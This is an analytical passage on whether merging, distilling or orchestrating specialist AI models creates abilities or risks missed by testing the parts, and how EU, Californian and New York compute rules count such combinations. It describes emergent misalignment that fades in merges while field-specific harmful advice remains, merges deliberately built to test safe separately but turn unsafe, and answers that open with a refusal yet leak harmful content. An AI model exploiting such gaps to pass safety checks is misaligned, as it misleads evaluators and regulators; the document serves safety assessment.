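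He and colleagues give two reasons why training on whole tasks worked better than training on single steps. Errors compound over a long task, and a model trained only on single steps may never have encountered the situations that arise halfway through. Both kinds of training used the same number of updates, but each whole task contains several steps, so some of the advantage of whole-task training may come from more practice.

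*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that required using both in one solution.

Other research suggests that combining skills can be learned as a separate skill. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model what various functions do to a string of text. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect, and Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't either.

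The skill also carried over to a different task. The model had to know the new task's basic operations already, but it needed no practice combining them. If larger skills transfer the same way, a developer could use harmless work to teach a model to combine skills, and the model could then apply that ability to hazardous components.

However, string puzzles are very different from laboratory work, and not every experiment has produced the same result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could do the individual steps of an algebra problem learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. When their earlier training had included some two-part examples, the same reinforcement learning helped a great deal. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

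A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning works by strengthening successful attempts, so it needs some to occur. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a batch of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is less than 1%, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. At the start of training, a model may solve short combinations often enough to learn from them, but not chains of three to five parts.

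*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. With reinforcement learning alone, a model stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. A warm-up on worked combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning.

Practice with short combinations also helps with longer ones in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Adding two-part problems to training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 58.5% to 78.4%. If the three parts are independent, the smaller model's gain corresponds to an increase in accuracy from 74% to 89% on each part. The model may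 therefore have become better at linking the parts, more reliable within each part, or both.

How well a model learns to combine skills can still depend on how they are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models learned to reuse familiar pieces in arrangements they hadn't seen. They learned calculations that split evenly into two halves before they learned long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided arrangements remained difficult throughout.

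These experiments used small models and tasks with answers that a program could check, but they give an assessor reason to distrust a low score from a newly combined model. The model may have both skills and lack only practice in using them together, and someone could give it that practice without any hazardous material. The assessor could therefore train the combined model briefly on harmless composed tasks, then test it on a composed task from a different subject. A large improvement would mean that the original score had underestimated what the specialists could do together.

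## Activation oracles: an ability that appears only with joint training

In the experiments on composed tasks, specialists had practised the skills each task needed. Training can also produce abilities that nobody intended, and an assessor may not think to test for them because nothing in a specialist's training suggests them. Zhou and Rodolà studied how merging affects two such abilities. The first, recovering a secret word, was strong only in the jointly trained model. The second survived a merge when both models had it but quickly disappeared when only one did.

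### How an activation oracle works

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. These numbers can contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but people can't read them directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they call activation oracles, to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

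To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target model on a prompt and copies the activations from one of its layers. The researcher then writes a question for the oracle, with a row of placeholder tokens in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one copied activation at each placeholder:

new activation = oracle's activation + (length of oracle's activation) × (copied activation ÷ length of copied activation)

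The scaling gives every copied activation the same length as the oracle's own, so the oracle can use activations from any layer. Each oracle is an adapter on the base model whose activations it is trained to interpret. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten GPU-hours.

Zhou and Rodolà used two oracles, which they call the parents, each trained on a single task. One answered yes-or-no questions about the text the target model was reading, such as whether a review was positive. The other answered questions about the target model's hidden instructions, such as what tone to use. A third oracle was trained on both tasks.

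The test was a game that none of the oracles had trained for. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's prompt or training data, so an oracle couldn't find it by reconstructing the text and had to recover something the model had inferred. Zhou and Rodolà counted only prompts on which the base model didn't already reveal the word. On Qwen3-8B, the joint oracle recovered 23.7% of the words, neither parent recovered more than 9.5%, and the merges recovered between 6.2% and 12.6%.

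This is superadditive even in the arithmetic sense, because the parents' scores sum to at most 19%. The best merge recovered 53% of the joint oracle's ability to find secret words, but 84% of the joint oracle's margin over guessing on yes-or-no questions, which one parent could already answer as well as the joint oracle. Someone who tested only this trained skill would have thought the merge fairly successful.

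### Why the merges fell short

A weighted merge of the two parents multiplies one task vector by α and the other by β, then adds both to the base weights. The sum of the scaled vectors always lies in the same plane as the two task vectors. The joint oracle's task vector points out of that plane, so no choice of α and β can reproduce it.

Zhou and Rodolà calculated the weighted sum of the parents' task vectors that comes closest to the joint oracle's task vector. It accounts for 37% of the joint vector's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on a second model, Gemma-2-9B. The joint vector therefore lies at an angle of about 53 degrees to the plane of possible weighted sums for Qwen and 57 degrees for Gemma. Allowing different values of α and β in each part of the network raised the shares only to 40% and 33%. The parents' task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the poor fit wasn't caused by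 them cancelling each other out.

Next, Zhou and Rodolà tested the remainder, the part of the joint vector that the closest weighted sum leaves out. When they added only the remainder to the base model, the model recovered no secret words. As they added more of it to the closest weighted sum, the score rose almost linearly from 9.7% to the joint oracle's 23.7%. The remainder and the parents' contribution are therefore complements, like planning and execution in a network attack, so testing the remainder alone would miss its value.

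The geometry is limited evidence because distance between weights doesn't measure ability. Two training runs on identical data can end with quite different weights and perform equally well, and some of the remainder may be accidental difference of this kind. Moving gradually from a weak model to any stronger one would also tend to raise the score. A second joint oracle, trained on the same data from a different random start, would be a useful comparison. If the first joint oracle's task vector accounted for only about 40% of the second's, we could infer little from the parents' 37% about what they lacked.

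The paper also gives a puzzling cosine of −0.43 between a remainder and one parent's task vector. The remainder from a best fit should be perpendicular to both parents, so this one may have been calculated in some other way.

The merges' poor scores don't depend on the geometry, though. Zhou and Rodolà tried many weightings, as well as TIES, which discards small changes and picks one direction for each weight that the parents moved in opposite directions. TIES can leave the sheet because it treats each weight separately, but it scored no better.

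### Did the tasks have to be trained together?

The joint oracle probably trained on more examples than either parent, which could explain some of its lead. Karvonen and colleagues tested how the quantity and variety of training data affect Qwen3-8B. Adding a new kind of task improved most scores when the total was held at 400,000 examples, and increasing the varied mixture to a million examples improved them further. Separating the two effects here would require training each parent on as many examples as the joint oracle and checking whether it still scored below 10%.

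An oracle's score also depends on how researchers question it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles often invent details. On the secret-word game, a single answer from one of the paper's oracles was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only words that at least eight agreed on, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the items. A parent that scores 9.5% may likewise have some useful information that single answers don't show. Sampling could also help the joint oracle, so it wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

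The gap may also vary between models. Karvonen and colleagues found that varied training helped much more with secret words on Qwen3-8B than on Gemma-2-9B, where an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions was already competitive with older methods. The 23.7% and the merge scores come from Qwen, so they may show the effect at its strongest.

Unlike a word problem that takes both mathematics and coding, recovering a secret word doesn't clearly require one skill from each parent. The joint oracle seems to have learned a more general way of reading activations because its training was varied. A hazardous version might be a model that trains on virology and software troubleshooting and becomes good at a laboratory task that neither covered. Rating a virology specialist and a troubleshooting specialist separately would not reveal that ability.

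If merging can't create the new ability, those low ratings would be roughly right for the merged model. They could still be badly wrong for a model trained on both datasets, and perhaps for a distilled one. In the small arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, a distilled student gained most of an ability that both of its teachers lacked. Distilling the two oracle parents into one student would show whether the same happens here.

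### A harmful trait that one or both parents have

Some models trained only on bad advice in one field also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà used it to study how merging affects a trait that was not directly trained but is already strong in a parent. They took published adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For each adapter, they measured the trained behaviour (bad advice in its own field) and the broad trait (harmful answers to general questions), using another language model to judge the answers.

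The medical and financial adapters had learned different behaviours but shared the broad trait. Zhou and Rodolà merged them with each other, then merged the medical adapter with a harmless one. The table gives the percentage of the trait that remained:

| | Partner 10% of the mix | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, partner shares the trait | 89 | 84 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen, partner lacks it | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 |
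| Llama, partner shares the trait | 92 | 86 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama, partner lacks it | 77 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

(When both adapters have the trait, 100% is the weighted average of their separate rates. When one lacks it, 100% is the rate of the medical adapter alone.)

When both adapters had a trait, it kept 83% to 96% of its strength across all the mixtures tested. When only one adapter had it, the trait weakened much faster than that adapter's share of the mix fell. Almost none of the trait remained in an equal mix, whereas a proportional decline would have left half.

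The trained behaviour faded more slowly than the broad trait. With 40% of the harmless partner, the Qwen medical model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of the broad trait. Across the four adapters, the trained behaviour lasted significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad trait did so in none. Using an unrelated mathematics or retrieval adapter instead gave the same pattern.

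This is a problem for anyone who tests a merged model with general questions. The broad trait would normally alert a tester that something is wrong, but it can disappear while the model still gives dangerous medical advice. The tester would need to ask questions in the field each part was trained in, which requires knowing what the parts were.

Zhou and Rodolà suggest that an adapter stores its trained behaviour more redundantly than the broad trait. They kept only a random 60% of each medical adapter's weight changes, without merging it with another adapter. About 20% to 30% of the trained behaviour survived, but never more than about 10% of the broad trait. When they kept the largest quarter of the changes in the Qwen medical adapter, it retained 86% of the trained behaviour and 74% of the trait. A random quarter retained neither. The trait therefore isn't stored in many tiny changes that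 merging loses.

There is some doubt about how stable the trait is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the trait, and further risky training didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, risky training could bring the trait back. How fast the trait fades in a merge might also depend on superficial features of the partner's training data. Zhou and Rodolà partly address this concern. They saw the same order of fading when the partner was an adapter filled with random numbers, although for one of the four adapters the difference was only a point.

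Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not models whose full set of weights had changed, and their models had 8 to 14 billion parameters. They tested two untrained abilities, neither of which is a hazardous skill such as troubleshooting a virology protocol. Their results are good evidence that untrained abilities can behave differently from trained ones in a merge, but not that a dangerous ability would follow either pattern.

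### Does a safe combination have safe parts?

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about combining agent skills, which can contain programs as well as written instructions. According to the theorem, every skill in a safe combination is safe, but safe skills can still form an unsafe combination.

The proof depends on counting arrangements. The theorem treats each skill as a set of basic capabilities, such as reading a file or sending a message, and considers every order in which an agent could use some or all of them. A skill with two capabilities allows four arrangements: each one alone, and the pair in either order. Two such skills have four capabilities between them if none overlap, and these allow

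4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64

arrangements. Eight of the 64 use only one skill. The other 56 exist only in the combination, so nobody checking the skills separately would see them. With three skills, the total rises to 1,956.

The combination includes every arrangement available to a single skill, so if all 64 arrangements are safe, the eight that belong to single skills must be safe too. But the safety of those eight doesn't guarantee the safety of all 64, because any of the other 56 could be harmful. The same reasoning applies to specialist models under orchestration if a user can still get everything from the combined system that each specialist would have provided alone.

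That condition can fail even under orchestration. A developer might put a biology specialist behind a program that blocks harmful requests, and the complete system could then be safe even though the specialist is unsafe when used directly. Passing a test is also weaker than being safe in the theorem's sense, which covers every arrangement. Testers try a small sample, and the program dividing up the work may never use the harmful specialist while they test.

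Merging weights breaks the condition more thoroughly because the parts are no longer available in their original form. The Qwen medical model lost nearly all of its broad misbehaviour when its adapter was merged equally with a harmless one, but the medical adapter on its own was as harmful as before. A retrieval adapter at its natural strength removed both the broad trait and the bad medical advice, even at a 10% share. An assessor who found either merged model safe would be wrong to conclude that its parts were safe.

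This matters if the developer also publishes the specialists or reuses them in another combination. The original adapter still exists, and merging it with one that shares its misbehaviour would preserve most of the trait. So a safe rating for a merged model shouldn't be applied to its specialists, or vice versa.

### Refusals after a merge

Merging can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, gave three models and several merges of them 1,733 unsafe prompts, and used another model to judge whether each answer was safe. The models are old, but the results show how much the choice of coefficients can matter:

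| | Safe answers | Science questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, a general model | 91.6% | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| WizardMath | 80.0% | 51.3% | 74.2% |
| MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics specialist | 65.0% | 57.2% | 70.6% |
| Merge, tuned automatically for skill | 48.3% | 57.0% | 74.0% |
| Merge, tuned by grid search for skill | 72.8% | 59.4% | 74.6% |
| Merge, tuned automatically for skill and safety | 81.1% | 59.6% | 73.7% |

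The merge tuned automatically for skill was less safe than any of its parents. Including safety examples in the tuning raised the merge's share of safe answers by almost 33 points, with little effect on its other scores. All three merges used the same method on the same models, so an assessor who knew only the parents' scores couldn't have predicted which result the developer would get.

The questions used for tuning, which the models had written themselves, may have been part of the problem. In a separate merge of Llama 3 with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist, using real questions raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 89.7% without any safety examples. OpenBioLLM alone gave safe answers 48.3% of the time. The merged model also did better on biomedical questions than either original model.

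Merging models doesn't always reduce safety. Song and Zheng describe research that used merging to restore safety lost during specialist training. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged three ordinary pairs of chat models. The merged models gave harmful answers to between 1.9% and 24.0% of unsafe prompts, about the same as the original models. They also showed that someone can deliberately build models that test as safe separately but become unsafe when merged.

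A merge can be less safe than its least safe parent, possibly because the weights responsible for refusals depend on each other. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied blocks of weights from models trained to refuse into matching models without that training. Adding more of these blocks sometimes made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. If refusal depends on several blocks working together, a merge that changes some more than others could disrupt it even when the parents refuse reliably.

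A merge can also preserve refusals and destroy a related skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained two versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, changing all of its weights and not just an adapter. One version learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful prompts. They merged the two equally, using four methods:

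| | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merges | 0.6% to 12.9% | 81.1% to 85.3% | 72.9% to 81.0% |

The merged models kept nearly all the refusals but lost most of the ability to grade harm. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so they evidently often failed to give a usable grade. They may have refused to grade the prompts or stopped using the required format, while keeping some ability to tell the harm levels apart.

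The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so the specialists hadn't learned directly opposed changes. But the refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer, so its changes dominated an equal merge. Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal specialist on the same number of examples as the grading specialist. Three of the four methods still scored no more than 10.5% on grading. The fourth reached 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%. The researchers didn't try different coefficients, so a better merge may be possible, as it was for the five specialists that Wu and colleagues combined.

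The length of a task vector doesn't measure how important a skill is. A little training could give a biology specialist dangerous knowledge, while a refusal specialist might have been trained for far longer. Merging the two with equal coefficients could produce a model that refuses almost everything and does badly on the few biology questions it answers, even though other coefficients would recover much of the biology.

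Merged models can also refuse in misleading ways. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes ordinary merges that begin an answer with a refusal and then give some of the harmful information, and others that refuse harmless medical or programming questions. An automatic test that checks only for an opening refusal would count the partly harmful answers as safe, so testers would have to read the whole answer. To measure what the merged model can do, they would also have to test a version trained to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

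## How rules written for single models count a combined one

A merged model can behave very differently from its parts, so it matters whether the law requires anyone to assess it again. The main laws on advanced AI apply above a certain amount of training compute, which regulators measure in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic a computer performs). The developer of a single model adds up its training runs, but for a combined model someone has to decide whether to include the specialists' training and how many times to count a base model they share.

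### What the EU adds up

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The provider, meaning whoever puts such a model on the market under their own name, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

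Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to train any weights the developer merges, but not the compute used to train the teachers of a distilled model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

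So the guidelines treat the two main ways of turning specialists into one model in opposite ways, although Wu and colleagues found that they preserved similar amounts of skill. The guidelines don't give a reason. A likely one is that it is very hard to work out how much of a helper model's training ends up as ability in the model it helps to train, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. But leaving out the teacher's compute can hide much of the training behind a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute.

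Orchestration adds nothing to any model's total because it changes no weights. Erben and colleagues justify this by arguing that running models side by side typically doesn't produce abilities beyond those of the individual models. The simulated attacks by Singer and colleagues give reason to doubt that argument, since a model that nearly always failed alone usually succeeded when other software carried out its plans.

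### Five specialists from one base

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses another 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train each of five specialists from it. Every specialist comes to

9 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²³ = 9.3 × 10²⁴

which is below the European line. If the developer merges all five and counts the base once, the total is

9 × 10²⁴ + 5 × (3 × 10²³) = 1.05 × 10²⁵

which is above it. Other ways of joining or counting the same specialists give different answers:

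| | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Merged, base counted once | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Merged, base counted five times | 4.65 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Five specialists with separate bases, all added | 4.65 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Only the largest part counted | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Distilled into a copy of the base | About 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Orchestrated | Five models at 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

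(The figure for distillation assumes that it takes 14% as much compute as training the specialists, which was the ratio of GPU-hours for the smaller model in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.)

The guidelines don't specify how many times to count a shared base. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, which is sensible because the developer trained it only once. Counting it five times would greatly overstate the training compute, and five specialists of this kind would then exceed the threshold with any base above 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 8.5 × 10²⁴.

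If the specialists share no base, their developers have actually used 4.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. But averaging the weights of models from different bases seldom works, so anyone combining them would probably use distillation, and none of the specialists' compute would count toward the official total. The combination that took the most compute to produce could therefore have one of the lowest official totals.

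The row that counts only the largest part comes from another proposal by Erben and colleagues, for developers who place existing models side by side inside one larger network. The guidelines contain no such exception. Erben and colleagues argue that adding up the compute of ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would overstate what the network can do. They acknowledge that their proposal could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

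The difference between one specialist and the merged model is smaller than the likely error in measuring either. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider whose merged model really took 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 8.1 × 10²⁴ in good faith. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of work that makes up less than 20% of the total. The five specialists' training, which matters most here, makes up 14%, so a regulator might never see a record of it.

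The total also depends much more on the size of the base than on what the developer combines. With a base of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, merging the same five specialists would produce a model at 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ threshold. With a base above 10²⁵, every specialist would already exceed the threshold before merging. Merging these five changes the legal result only if the base lies between 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴.

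A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the line, but it can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts benchmark results as evidence for this, but not a promise of safeguards, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The evidence would have to come from the merged model or a sound forecast of its abilities, since the specialists' own scores could be far lower than the merged model's.

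### When somebody else does the merging

The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. It took this view partly because merging and distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. If one developer trains a base model, trains five specialists from it and merges them, all seven apparently count as one model in law. Once that model counts as a systemic risk, the developer has to keep assessing it throughout its life.

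Different rules apply to someone who downloads the specialists and merges them. In principle, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the European Commission tests whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For one of the five specialists, that threshold is 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Merging uses almost no compute, so the person would normally not become a provider.

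The modification arguably includes training the other four specialists, but that would take only 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13% of the original model's compute. The person would have to add 11 such specialists to pass one third. If the specialists had separate bases, however, the other four would add 3.72 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the original model's compute.

Whether a merge makes someone a provider can also depend on whether the original developer published its compute figures. If the person merging the models can't find out or estimate the original's compute, and the model isn't in the systemic-risk class, the limit falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP. A single extra specialist trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would use nine times that limit, provided that its training counts as part of the modification.

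The Commission chose a relative limit because modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and training a larger model takes more compute. That reasoning applies to fine-tuning but not to merging, which needs no new data. In the example, the merged model could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone becoming its provider. The Commission's guidelines don't discuss this case.

The Commission could try to close the gap by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. But somebody has to notice the model first. The duties also still fall on a provider, so designation would not help much if nobody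 qualifies as one.

### Can one model's assessment stand for another's?

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to do a full risk assessment, at least before a model goes on the market, and to run lighter tests at chosen points during development. Providers don't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

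That exception matters because the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model. If five specialists and the model merged from them are legally one model, the specialists' test results are part of its earlier assessments. The provider could then argue that tests of the biology specialist still cover the merged model's biology skills. This may be reasonable for textbook knowledge, but it would be wrong for a project that also needs planning, because nobody tested biology and planning together.

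The Code also lets a provider rely on the assessment of a different model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic as an example. If the company can show that its largest model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that a provider doesn't need outside evaluators if the model has already been shown to be comparably safe, or if the provider can't find any after reasonable efforts.

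This makes sense for Haiku, which is probably weaker than Opus at nearly everything. But a merged model is usually stronger than each of its specialists in at least one domain, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, so a comparison across every domain would show that no single specialist could substitute for it.

The comparison is weaker if the provider can choose a different reference model for each risk. The provider could compare the merged model's biology skills with the biology specialist's, and its hacking skills with the cyber specialist's. The merged model might score no higher than the reference each time and pass without attempting a task that needs both skills. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the judgement depends on benchmark performance and how similar the models are. To prevent this mistake, the benchmarks would have to include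 tasks that combine skills.

Under the Code, providers should consider the software that someone could foreseeably connect to a model. A provider that sells only a planner should therefore consider the biology specialist that customers will link to it. But the Code's Safety & Security Chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and a planner trained with 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would normally fall outside it.

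### California, New York and a draft treaty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. The merged model in the example would be far below this threshold. If the example were scaled up tenfold, the base model would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, each specialist would again fall just below the threshold, and the merged model would exceed it, at 1.05 × 10²⁶.

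The law doesn't mention merging, but the developer here applied all five rounds of specialist training to the same base, so the natural reading is to add the rounds together. Someone who merged downloaded specialists would have a better argument for exemption, because other people did the training.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A large developer would therefore have to report on a merged model that qualified as a frontier model, not just on its parts. But the law doesn't prescribe tests. The developer sets out its methods in its own safety framework, and could omit tasks that need several skills at once.

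New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same 10²⁶ threshold and also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. This addressed part of the gap in the European count, but it wouldn't have covered a model distilled from five specialists that were each below the threshold, because none of the specialists would have been a frontier model. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's, partly by relying on developers' own safety frameworks, so it too leaves much of the choice of tests to the developer.

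The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft international agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models using more than 10²³ FLOP. It would also require monitoring of smaller runs, down to 10²² FLOP. Both the base model in the example and the extra training for each specialist would be illegal, so there would be no legal combination to test.

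The same problem arises at a tenth of the scale. A base of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and five specialists at 3 × 10²² FLOP each would all be within the limits. Merged, they would total 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the cap, even though no single training run would have exceeded it. Inspectors would have to add up the separate runs to notice.

A treaty could also count every computation in a model's history, including the training of its teachers and of any models that wrote its training data. In the original example, this would raise the distilled model's count from about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.07 × 10²⁵, close to the merged model's. It would remove the advantage of distillation, but inspectors would need records from every developer in the model's history. Tracing model-written text that developers collected from the public web would be nearly impossible.

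### Should someone reassess every combination?

The case for reassessing a merged model is that no method of calculating its properties from its parts has proved reliable. For example, the merges that Hammoud and colleagues made from the same chat models differed widely in safety depending on the tuning. A rule based only on compute would treat those merges as identical. Merging also takes only minutes and adds almost no compute, so a developer could assess every specialist properly and still release an untested merge the same afternoon.

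The case against requiring a full assessment of every combined model is partly that there are so many possible combinations. Five specialists allow 26 combinations of two or more, and 20 allow 1,048,555, not counting variations in how much of each is used. A full assessment of hazardous capabilities can also require security experts, specialised test networks or a long laboratory trial, which no hobbyist merging models at home can provide.

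Legal duties could also fall on people who did little of the work. Providers of open models are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but the European Commission withdraws those exemptions for models with systemic risk. A volunteer who merged five downloaded models and became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to arrange adversarial testing, track incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if the weights were already public. The Commission defends its one-third rule as letting most developers build on existing models without these duties.

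Some accounting proposals would further protect volunteers who merge open models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all of a project's own costs but exclude existing open resources, so a volunteer's total would be close to zero. Erben and colleagues worry that adding up compute could discourage useful merges, because the total grows faster than the capabilities. Both points are fair for ordinary models, but neither helps an assessor judge whether a particular merge is dangerous.

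Regulators also have limited capacity. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety & Security Chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models. This would make the workload manageable, but it would leave the merged model in the example far below the threshold.

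Fully assessing every merge is therefore unrealistic, but that is a weak reason not to run a short test on the merges that developers release. The Code already requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that a provider chooses. A provider could treat every merge or distillation it plans to release as a trigger point, and test the resulting model on a few composed tasks in biology and cyber. Only a model that did much better than its specialists would need the full assessment.

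The original developer of a published specialist is better placed to test it than the many people who download it. The developer could try the most likely combinations before release, much as OpenAI trained hazardous versions of gpt-oss before publishing that model. But it can't foresee a specialist that somebody else trains a year later. A law could require whoever releases the new specialist or the merge to test that combination, and could give small developers free tests and computing time. The duty would then apply even to those who had used less than a third of an original model's compute.
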